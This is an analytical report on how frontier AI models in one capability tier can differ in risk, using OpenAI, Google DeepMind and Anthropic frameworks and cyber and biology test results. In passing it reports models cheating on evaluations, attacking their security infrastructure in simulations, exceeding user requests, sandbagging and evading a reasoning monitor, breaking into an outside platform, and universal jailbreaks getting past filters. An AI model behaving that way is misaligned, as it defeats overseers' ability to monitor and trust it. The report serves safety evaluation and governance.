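# Differences in risk between AI models placed in the same capability tier

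## Capability tiers, risk and variation within a tier

In a frontier safety framework, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what protections it will add once a model has them. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily, but the law has begun to address the same practices. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the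 foundation.

All three companies sort models by capability. A capability threshold is a predefined level of a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a known biological weapon, at which the developer must assess the model further or strengthen its safeguards. A capability tier is the range between one threshold and the next, and every model in a tier faces the same stated minimum requirements. Models in the same tier can still differ in risk, because one may be just above the threshold and another far above it, and because they may reach different users and have different safeguards. A developer can respond in roughly four ways: keep a few coarse tiers and accept the differences, add finer tiers, estimate each model's risk on a continuous scale, or judge every model separately on its own evidence.

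### The if-then rule

Under each framework, if tests indicate that a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before deploying the model or, in the gravest cases, before developing it further. Safeguards are any measures that lower the risk at a given level of capability. They include training a model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that screen requests and answers, limits on who gets access, monitoring, and security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could run without the developer's controls).

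OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) starts with a threat model, an account of how one particular severe harm could come about. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI derives a threshold from the threat model and then runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance at which the model may have the ability in question. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings, with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). This effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and OpenAI treats the result of any one round as a lower bound on that ability.

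When a model scores past the indicative threshold, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether it has crossed the capability threshold. The group considers the results and how far it trusts the tests, and may first ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming (a deliberate attempt to draw out harmful behaviour) or a wet-lab study. If the group decides that the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI staff compile a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to harm with the measures against it and assesses the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

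Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) has a similar sequence with an explicit safety margin. The company sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the real thresholds, because a model might otherwise cross a real one before the next assessment.

OpenAI had to apply the rule at its upper end in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had abilities at its highest cyber threshold. That uncertainty was enough to trigger the "then" half of the rule. By 18 August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was monitoring all use of Astra with tools and requiring its strictest security for Astra workloads. A significant number of those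 workloads were paused until they could meet that standard. OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

A test score can take many values, but the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the score falls. The label leaves out the rest of the information, though OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sees the full results and can ask for more than the minimum.

### The thresholds of three developers

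OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open new, unprecedented pathways. A model at High must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical must also have them during development. The 2025 revision dropped two lower labels, "low" and "medium", which had no operational role.

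| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help, beyond what unlimited use of 2021's tools would give, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class of the US Centers for Disease Control; or, with tools and equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human intervention |
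| Cybersecurity | Clears away obstacles that now limit the scale of cyber attacks, for instance by automatically carrying out whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in real attacks | With tools, finds and develops working exploits for unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened critical systems without human intervention; or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |
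| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research: either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

The 2025 text does not specify safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified some, and expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response at this level and that the document contained very little about the tests themselves. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it still cited the 2025 update, although it had announced a revision two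 weeks earlier.

Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, and defines each CCL as the minimal set of abilities a model would need for one of them. Each CCL has a recommended level of security for the model's weights, on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Version 3.1 of its framework added a lower set of thresholds, the Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is significant but less than severe. When announcing version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) noted that it also applies some protections below any CCL as standard practice.

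| CCL | Definition | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift 1 | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift in reference scenarios, with additional expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Gives enough uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, so that additional expected harm at severe scale is a reasonable result | 2+ |
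| Machine learning R&D acceleration 1 | Has already sped up AI development, so that progress runs substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Machine learning R&D automation 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | 4 |

"Uplift" is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI.

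Anthropic's scheme has changed the most. Earlier versions required the company to move up to the next AI Safety Level (ASL), a numbered set of safeguards, when a model reached certain thresholds. ASL-3, for example, had one standard for deployment and another for security. Version 2.1, of March 2025, split the threshold for AI research into the ability to fully automate entry-level research work and the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling. By February 2026, Anthropic conceded that it could no longer rule out the research threshold with much confidence. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but called the assessments more subjective than it would like and published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

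Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite, built around Risk Reports that quantify risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models. Two thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. A third covers AI research. In version 3.1, of April 2026, Anthropic explained that a model meets this third threshold when AI doubles the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace happen in one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not count. Version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, revised CB-2 to track the underlying threat more closely. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, Anthropic has since activated part of the policy. This evidence is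 second-hand, but it is enough reason not to assume that the AI research threshold is still uncrossed.

### Capability and risk

Capability is what a model can do under test. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, over a stated period and set of scenarios. The simplest way to combine them is expected harm:

expected harm = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × severity of the harm in it)

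Capability affects both terms, but so do many other factors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that whether someone can misuse a system to build a weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them, and that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it.

The frameworks use three notions of risk. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what is already possible with other available models and tools. For example, if a model with no safeguards would cause 40 units of expected harm a year, its inherent risk is 40. If safeguards prevent 90% of that harm, the residual risk is 4. If attackers could cause 3 of those 4 units with another developer's model, the marginal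 risk is 1.

A model's marginal risk can change even if the model does not. Google DeepMind lets its assessors consider whether another public model is equally capable and less well protected, in which case a new release adds little risk. OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards after a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, but only if it rigorously confirms that this has happened, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, announces the adjustment, and stays more protective than the rival. The thresholds are measured against a fixed baseline (the tools of 2021, or a world without generative AI), so a model can be well above a threshold and still add little risk when it is released.

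The definitions don't fully separate capability from risk. Three of Google DeepMind's CCLs refer to "additional expected harm", which is a statement about risk, and its acceleration CCL describes something that has happened in the world. OpenAI's thresholds are closer to lists of tasks. In all three frameworks, though, the threshold test comes before the full assessment of safeguards and deployment, and the tier label reflects only the result of that test.

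### What can differ above one threshold

Models in the same tier differ most obviously in how far they exceed its threshold. A CCL is a minimal set of abilities, so a model may exceed it by any amount. Models can also meet the same threshold with different abilities. OpenAI's definition of High cyber capability joins its criteria with "or", so one model might qualify because it can run whole attacks against reasonably hardened targets, and another because it can find and exploit vulnerabilities, even though it could not complete an operation.

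Propensity, a model's tendency to act harmfully when it has the chance, matters most where the model itself is the source of danger. OpenAI distinguishes this case from misuse by a malicious person and plans separate safeguards for it. Google DeepMind accepts weaker safeguards for a model at its machine learning R&D thresholds if the evidence suggests that misalignment is unlikely, and wants stronger ones if the evidence suggests the opposite. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also separates capability from propensity in its argument on misalignment. It claims first that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and finally, with varying confidence, that Anthropic's defences would catch what remains. Two models with identical test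 scores could differ considerably on the later claims.

Safeguards also vary, even when the written minimum is the same, because a refusal or classifier that works in one product may fail in another. They may also be missing where the developer has misjudged the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

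Risk also depends on how widely a model is available and which tools come with that access. Google DeepMind notes that a small private deployment may pose substantially less risk than a large public one. OpenAI calls for a new assessment when a significant change in deployment, such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it, makes the old one unreliable. Its later guide, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), assigns sandboxes to research, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal use, and defences against large-scale misuse to public release.

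Developers do not control the state of outside defences. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate weight security at its cyber CCL partly because it expects automated cyber-defence and social adaptation to reduce the harm from a stolen model. It is less hopeful about defences against some biological and chemical threats. Timing also matters, because if two equally capable cyber models are released a year apart, defenders may have used the first to repair software before the second is released.

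These factors tend to multiply, so moderate differences in each can produce a large difference in risk. In a hypothetical pair from one tier, the second model might succeed at harmful tasks twice as often as the first, reach three times as many would-be attackers, and have safeguards that let through 5% of attempts instead of 1%. Its expected harm would then be thirty times the first's. The factors can also offset one another, because developers usually put stronger safeguards on a model they know is more capable. The actual difference in risk between models in one tier therefore has to be measured.

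### Measuring variation within a tier

Within-tier variation means differences in expected harm between models that a framework places in the same tier. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, makes it possible to say how large it is compared with the differences between tiers. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Let H be the expected harm of a model picked at random from some set, and T the model's tier. Then

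Var(H) = Var(E[H | T]) + E[Var(H | T)]

The first term on the right is the between-tier variance, which measures how far the tier means lie from the overall mean. The second term is the within-tier variance, which measures the average spread of models around their tier's mean. The two always add up to the total variance.

Consider four hypothetical models and a single threshold, with expected harm in arbitrary units.

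| Tier | Expected harm of its two models | Tier average | Variance inside the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Above the threshold | 4 and 40 | 22 | 324 |

The overall average is 11.75. Each tier average lies 10.25 away from it, so the between-tier variance is 10.25 squared, or about 105. The within-tier variance is the average of 0.25 and 324, or about 162, which is 61% of the total variance of 267. The threshold separates the models correctly by risk, since both models above it are more dangerous than both models below. But someone who knew only the tier labels would estimate the risk of each upper model at 22, which is 18 too high for one and 18 too low for the other.

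The within-tier share of 61% depends on the scale used for harm. When harm is measured in natural units, one extreme model dominates the variance, because variance squares each model's distance from the mean. The share falls to 38% on a logarithmic scale, which treats a tenfold difference the same at every level. Logarithms suit a regulator who cares about ratios, or who doubts that anyone can estimate harm to better than an order of magnitude, but a regulator who cares about total expected harm would do better with natural units.

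It also matters whether H is inherent or residual risk. Suppose that the 4 and the 40 are inherent risks, and that the safeguards required above the threshold remove 90% of the harm from each model. The upper tier then has residual risks of 0.4 and 4, while the lower tier still has 1 and 2. The tier averages are now close, at 2.2 and 1.5, and 93% of the variance, which is much smaller than before, lies within tiers. A uniform safeguard narrows the gap between tiers but leaves the ratio between models within a tier unchanged. OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess whether the remaining risk of a particular deployment is low enough, rather than aiming for a uniform percentage reduction. To the extent that their assessments are accurate, the more dangerous model gets stronger safeguards.

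### The open top tier

If capability limits harm, the thresholds above and below a tier limit how much expected harm can vary among the models in it. When expected harm must lie within a band of width *w*, its variance cannot exceed *w*²/4. In the example, with a threshold at 3 units of harm, the variance in the lower tier could not exceed 2.25. Google DeepMind relies on a cap of this kind when it treats the risk from a model below every threshold as acceptable, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities to contribute substantially to serious harm.

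The top tier has no upper limit. If only the most dangerous of the four models changes, the figures change as follows.

| Expected harm of the most dangerous model | Between-tier variance | Within-tier variance | Share within tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 8 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 30% |
| 40 | 105 | 162 | 61% |
| 400 | 10,050 | 19,602 | 66% |

The share levels off at two-thirds because an extreme model also raises the average of its tier. The absolute spread keeps growing with the square of the gap, and nearly all of it is in the upper tier. But the label and the stated minimum are the same in every row.

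An open tier can hide large differences in risk, though not if it contains only one model or several similar ones. A developer can also add a threshold when the tier grows crowded, and Anthropic committed in version 2.1 to re-examining its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. But the top tiers begin fairly low in some domains. Google DeepMind has a single CCL each for cyber attacks, for manipulation, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so every model past one of those points belongs to an open tier. OpenAI's open cyber tier starts at Critical and now includes Astra, so a successor several times as capable would have the same label.

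## How much models in the same tier differ

No public source gives a measured level of risk for each model, so the spread in risk within a tier has to be inferred from proxies. Most of these proxies are capability tests, which don't measure harm. They measure, for example, how many hacking challenges a model solves, how often it gets through a simulated company network, or how well it predicts the outcome of a biology experiment.

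The best evidence on how much models in the same tier differ comes from OpenAI's High tier for cyber attacks. At least seven models entered it between February and August 2026, and outside testers examined several of them. OpenAI has rated two later models Critical, the next tier up, so we can look at both the lower and upper edges of High.

### OpenAI's High cyber tier

The first model in the tier was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February. OpenAI rated it High as a precaution in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, because the company could not rule out that level of capability. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It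 had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

On two of the three tests, GPT-5.3-Codex did little or no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had placed below High. The two models scored the same on professional capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. On CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. The difference was clear only on the third test, a set of 15 simulated network attacks, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex in the lower tier because it lacked operational consistency, but on CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to test consistency, the two models were only three percentage points apart.

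OpenAI then added stronger models to the tier. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model for which it used its High cyber safeguards, and GPT-5.5 followed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records that in July the company gave the same rating to all three models in a new family: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper version; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI kept that rating for the updated versions of Sol and Luna it released in August.

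The three members of the GPT-5.6 family differed considerably even on release day. OpenAI tested them on 63 capture-the-flag challenges, chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex seldom solved them even with a large computing budget. Sol scored 96.7%, Terra scored between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Luna scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Choosing the challenges this way exaggerates Sol's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex, but Sol's score still puts it well above the bottom of the tier.

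Models in the same tier also differ on longer tasks. Irregular, a company that tests models for offensive cyber ability, has a benchmark called CyScenarioBench in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, keep to constraints and recover from setbacks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges, while Sol solved 7 of 11 five months later. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found GPT-5.3-Codex strong on bounded, well-defined tasks and weak at long-range planning.

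The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has them attack simulated networks. Its best-known simulation, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from a first foothold in a corporate network to full compromise. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Sol in 7 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally able models would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. AISI judged that Sol, once given access and instructions, could attack at least small company networks with weak security. It also noted that the simulated networks are smaller and simpler than real ones.

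The table below compares pairs of models within OpenAI's High tier. The expert-task scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The other figures come from OpenAI, which reports the outside testers' results.

| Test | What it measures | Weaker model | Stronger model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI expert tasks, earlier round | Short, difficult hacking problems | GPT-5.4: 52.4% | GPT-5.5: 71.4% | 1.4 |
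| AISI expert tasks, later round | Short, difficult hacking problems | GPT-5.5: 85.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 95.0% | 1.1 |
| The Last Ones | Completing a 32-step network attack | GPT-5.5: 2 of 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7 of 10 | 3.5 |
| Doing Life | Reaching step 21 of 23 in a better-defended network | GPT-5.5: 1 of 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3 of 10 | 3.0 |
| CyScenarioBench | Average success in multi-stage scenarios | GPT-5.5: about 25% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 28% | 1.1 |
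| FrontierCyber | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products | GPT-5.5: 11 of 205 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 19 of 197 | 1.8 |

GPT-5.5 has two different scores on AISI's expert tasks, so combining the rows does not show how many times better Sol is than GPT-5.4.

The ratio between GPT-5.5's and Sol's results ranges from 1.1 to 3.5 depending on the test, partly because small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, a model that got each step right 95.1% of the time would finish the range in 20% of attempts, while one that got each step right 98.9% of the time would finish in 70%. How much the two models differ in risk therefore depends on which kind of task real attacks resemble. OpenAI holds that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, which suggests the larger ratios are more relevant. But it designs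 its safeguards to break the chain at several points, and a human attacker can step in where a model gets stuck, which both suggest the smaller ratios are more relevant.

Another common measure, the "time horizon", is less useful here. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete on its own with a given reliability. This also measures ability, mostly at ordinary software work. When METR tested Sol, it detected so many attempts to cheat, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, that it did not consider the result robust.

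Irregular's shorter challenges have scores for two models below the High threshold and three above it, which is enough for a rough version of the variance calculation above.

| Model | OpenAI's cyber tier | Network attack | Vulnerability research | Evading defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | 68% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Below High | 100% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High | 86% | 72% | 53% |
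| GPT-5.5 | High | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 98% | 91% | 56% |

Differences within tiers account for 82% of the variance in the network scores, 80% in vulnerability research and 56% in evasion, where all five models scored close together. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is one tier below GPT-5.3-Codex, did at least as well in every category. The percentages deserve little weight as estimates because there are only five models, Irregular may not have used the same challenges in both rounds, and it ran GPT-5.3-Codex in different software from the two GPT-5.2 models. Still, a model's tier is a poor guide to its score on this suite, partly because OpenAI did not use the suite to set the threshold.

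### The upper edge of the tier

Sol stayed below Critical because it could not finish the hardest exploits. OpenAI ran it for days at a time against browsers and other widely used, well-defended software. It found credible memory-safety flaws and used some of them to gain partial control of the program, but it did not produce a complete working exploit. GPT-5.5 had only managed to cause a crash with one of the flaws that gave Sol partial control. According to OpenAI, Sol searched widely enough but lacked judgement about which leads deserved more effort.

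OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber from Sol for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) reports that the model found two previously unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which together allow an attacker to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's internal barriers. It also found three critical vulnerabilities in a popular database and more than 400 vulnerabilities in an operating system's kernel that could give an attacker higher privileges. OpenAI rated the model High because it judged that the gains over Sol on specialised tasks were not enough for Critical. By then, the High tier included both a model that had solved no multi-stage scenario and one that had found hundreds of serious flaws in major software.

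Astra ended this run on 1 September. In expert-led tests, OpenAI found that it could build a full attack on a hardened browser, so that opening a single HTML file let it run commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke 10 of 22 targets modelled on the software that contains OpenAI's own models, compared with 1 for Sol. On SRE-Bench, which asks a model to work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the problems within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol, and used about a quarter as many output tokens.

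GPT-6 Cyber has joined Astra in the Critical tier, but it is available to far fewer people. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November with a Critical rating, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI claimed that the model had helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. It was released to a small group of vetted customers, whereas Astra was released to the general public with its most advanced cyber functions restricted.

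Tiers separate models only by capabilities for which a framework sets a threshold. The three Anthropic thresholds described earlier cover chemical and biological weapons and AI research, so none separates models by cyber ability. On the AISI expert tasks that Digital Watch reported, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and its Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones.

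### Biology, where the spread looks smaller

Sol and Astra are in different tiers for cyber attacks, but both are in the High tier for biological and chemical weapons. Their results in biology are much closer than their results in cyber attacks. The table shows scores from OpenAI and from SecureBio, a nonprofit that researches catastrophic biological risk, all as OpenAI published them.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indicative threshold for Critical |
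|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% | none |
| World-Class Bio | 67.6% | 61.6% | none |
| Reproducing published biological AI models | 69% | 83% | none |
| Predicting whether a viral shell will package | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting the effect of mutations on a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which host cells a coronavirus can enter | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

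Astra was clearly better in two rows, worse in one and about the same in the rest. Some of its scores come from a version that OpenAI trained not to refuse, which tends to raise them. The largest gain was in reproducing published AI models, a task that relies heavily on programming. A generation of progress seems to have widened the gap far more in cyber ability than in biology, so the gap between two models within one company's tier can vary by domain.

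These tests might miss a real difference. OpenAI suspects that two of its four tests for the High threshold have become too easy to distinguish strong models, and its tests for Critical use proxy tasks for weapons work and don't measure what a malicious person could achieve. SecureBio's overall judgement of Sol suggests that models also vary in ways scores don't capture. OpenAI reports that SecureBio concluded Sol could give substantial uplift to some actors, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, despite the model's important weaknesses in judgement and communication. A model that makes a trained biologist much more effective with known agents is well past OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns novices, but may not be near Critical. Anthropic's scheme has a similar gap between CB-1 and CB-2. Because skilled people are more likely to succeed in the first place, two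 models in that gap could give novices about the same help but differ a good deal in expected harm.

### The same ability behind different safeguards

Risk can also vary when ability is fixed. For example, OpenAI gives ordinary users Sol with filters that screen requests and answers. Approved security professionals can use it without those filters through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Both configurations have the same weights and abilities, and are in the same tier.

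On a set of advanced cyber requests, such as getting past a login system or chaining exploits together, OpenAI found that Sol completed 1.5% with the filters and 2.0% without them. The filters made little difference because Sol's training already makes it refuse nearly all such requests when someone asks plainly. GPT-5.6-Cyber, whose training reduces refusals, completed 95.0%. It did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark, but Sol did better on a harder one under the standard limit and wrote better vulnerability reports. So two models with broadly similar skills and the same High label differ by a factor of about 60 in how often they do what an attacker might ask. OpenAI compensates by restricting who can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, so most of the remaining risk depends on how well it vets customers and whether anyone steals their accounts.

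Testing with plain requests understates the effect of the filters, because a serious attacker would try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training to refuse. OpenAI used automated search to find universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, and measured how many tasks Sol would complete on a benchmark of security problems when given the best one.

| Configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks completed |
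|---|---|
| No jailbreak, full ability | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the filters as they stood in early testing | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI added further protections | 0% |

The jailbreak left the model's ability almost intact. The remaining differences came from the filters, which cut this attack's success rate from 83% to 10% and then to zero. A capability threshold would treat all four configurations alike. The last row is weak evidence about other attacks, because OpenAI had adjusted its protections in response to this one.

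On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It reserves Mythos 5.1 for hand-picked organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). If the two models have the same underlying abilities and differ only in their safeguards, they have the same inherent risk, and any capability test would put them in the same tier. Their residual risks would still differ, though it isn't obvious which would be higher. A lightly protected model used by a few trusted organisations could cause less harm than a heavily protected one with millions of users, but it could cause more if one of those organisations lost control of its access.

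### Whether stronger safeguards closed the gap

If OpenAI matched its safeguards to each model, as its framework requires, the models could differ widely in ability but only slightly in residual risk. Sol in July could then have been no riskier than GPT-5.3-Codex was in February.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards within the High tier. It says it did so with every launch after February, and the system cards describe much of the change. GPT-5.3-Codex was trained to refuse harmful actions and launched with a two-stage monitor for dangerous conversations and a system of strikes against accounts. Any logged-in user had the advanced cyber functions by default, and only frequent users of them had to verify their identity. By July, OpenAI was blocking large-scale automated vulnerability research and chained exploit development for everyone outside its trusted-access programme. It had added activation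 classifiers to Sol and Terra, but not to Luna, the least capable of the three. These classifiers monitor the model's internal state as it writes an answer and pause the output if they detect signs of harmful content. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks and gave four private firms over a month to test the system.

It is harder to say how much this lowered the risk. OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but how much still gets through depends on how much the earlier safeguards blocked. For example, if the old safeguards blocked 1% of harmful attempts and the new ones block 10%, the share getting through fell only from 99% to 90%. If the old ones blocked 9% and the new ones block 90%, it fell from 91% to 10%.

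The tenfold increase in blocking could leave Sol with more or less residual risk than GPT-5.5, depending on how much the old safeguards blocked. A rough calculation can assume that the number of attempts stays the same and that harm per successful attempt rises 3.5-fold, which is the difference between the two models on The Last Ones. Residual risk then stays level if the share of attempts that get through falls to 1/3.5 of what it was. With a tenfold increase in blocking, this happens if the old safeguards blocked about 7.4% of harmful attempts. Sol would have more residual risk than GPT-5.5 if they blocked less than that, and less if they blocked more. If the calculation instead used a test where the two models are nearly equal, almost any improvement in safeguards would be enough to offset the difference in ability.

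Safeguards do not narrow the difference in ability between two models for an attacker who has a working jailbreak. AISI tried to break Sol's protections over several rounds, with more information about the filters than a real attacker would have. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round, often within hours, and that they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it learned of, but AISI expects that more testing would find similar ones.

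Even a few attackers with a working jailbreak can change which model is riskier. In a hypothetical tier, the newer model does three times as much harm per successful attempt as the older one, but its safeguards stop 99% of ordinary attempts instead of 90%. If nobody has a jailbreak, the newer model's expected harm is 70% lower. If people with a working jailbreak make 5% of the attempts, it is 23% higher. The two models' expected harm is equal when that share is about 3.4%. Better filters do reduce the differences in remaining risk between models, but mainly for attackers who would have achieved little anyway.

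Not every layer of protection improved with Sol, whose own refusals in biology were slightly worse than GPT-5.5's. On the most severe category of requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. OpenAI relies on its monitors to catch what the model lets through, and they flagged 94.8% of the dangerous cases in its biology test set and 80.6% in its cyberattack test set. OpenAI built both sets to be difficult, so these figures don't show how much gets through in ordinary use. Sol was also more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted in coding tasks, although the rates were low, and filters against malicious users do little to prevent this.

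Astra is in a higher tier than Sol but has better results on several measures of safety. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. In a simulation that set models very hard tasks and tempted them to attack the surrounding security infrastructure, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra's public use for unauthorised actions and can stop them automatically.

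Judging by the refusal rates, about 4.8 times as many jailbreak attempts got past Sol's own training as past Astra's. This more than offsets Astra's advantage on SRE-Bench, where it solved 1.4 times as many problems, but is far too small to offset its advantage in breaking software targets, where it broke ten times as many. Some of the improvement in refusals may also be less general than it looks. OpenAI notes that it generated its fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so Sol would be expected to do worse on them. It later cautioned that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not show that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

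Astra is also harder to supervise. When OpenAI told the models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade the monitor, so this is evidence that Astra can do so, not that it tends to. An assessor could judge either the High model or the Critical one to be riskier, depending on how much weight they give to refusals, hacking ability and this loss of oversight.

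## The case for a few coarse tiers

In April 2025 OpenAI cut the number of levels in its framework from four to two. The December 2023 version had graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI had hoped that tracking these gradations would help it get ahead of growing threats and tailor its safeguards, though it called the boundaries speculative.

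### From four levels to two

Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a model had two grades in each category, one before safeguards and one after. OpenAI planned to find the second by rerunning the same tests on the safeguarded model. It could deploy a model only if the second grade was medium or below, and develop it further only if that grade was high or below.

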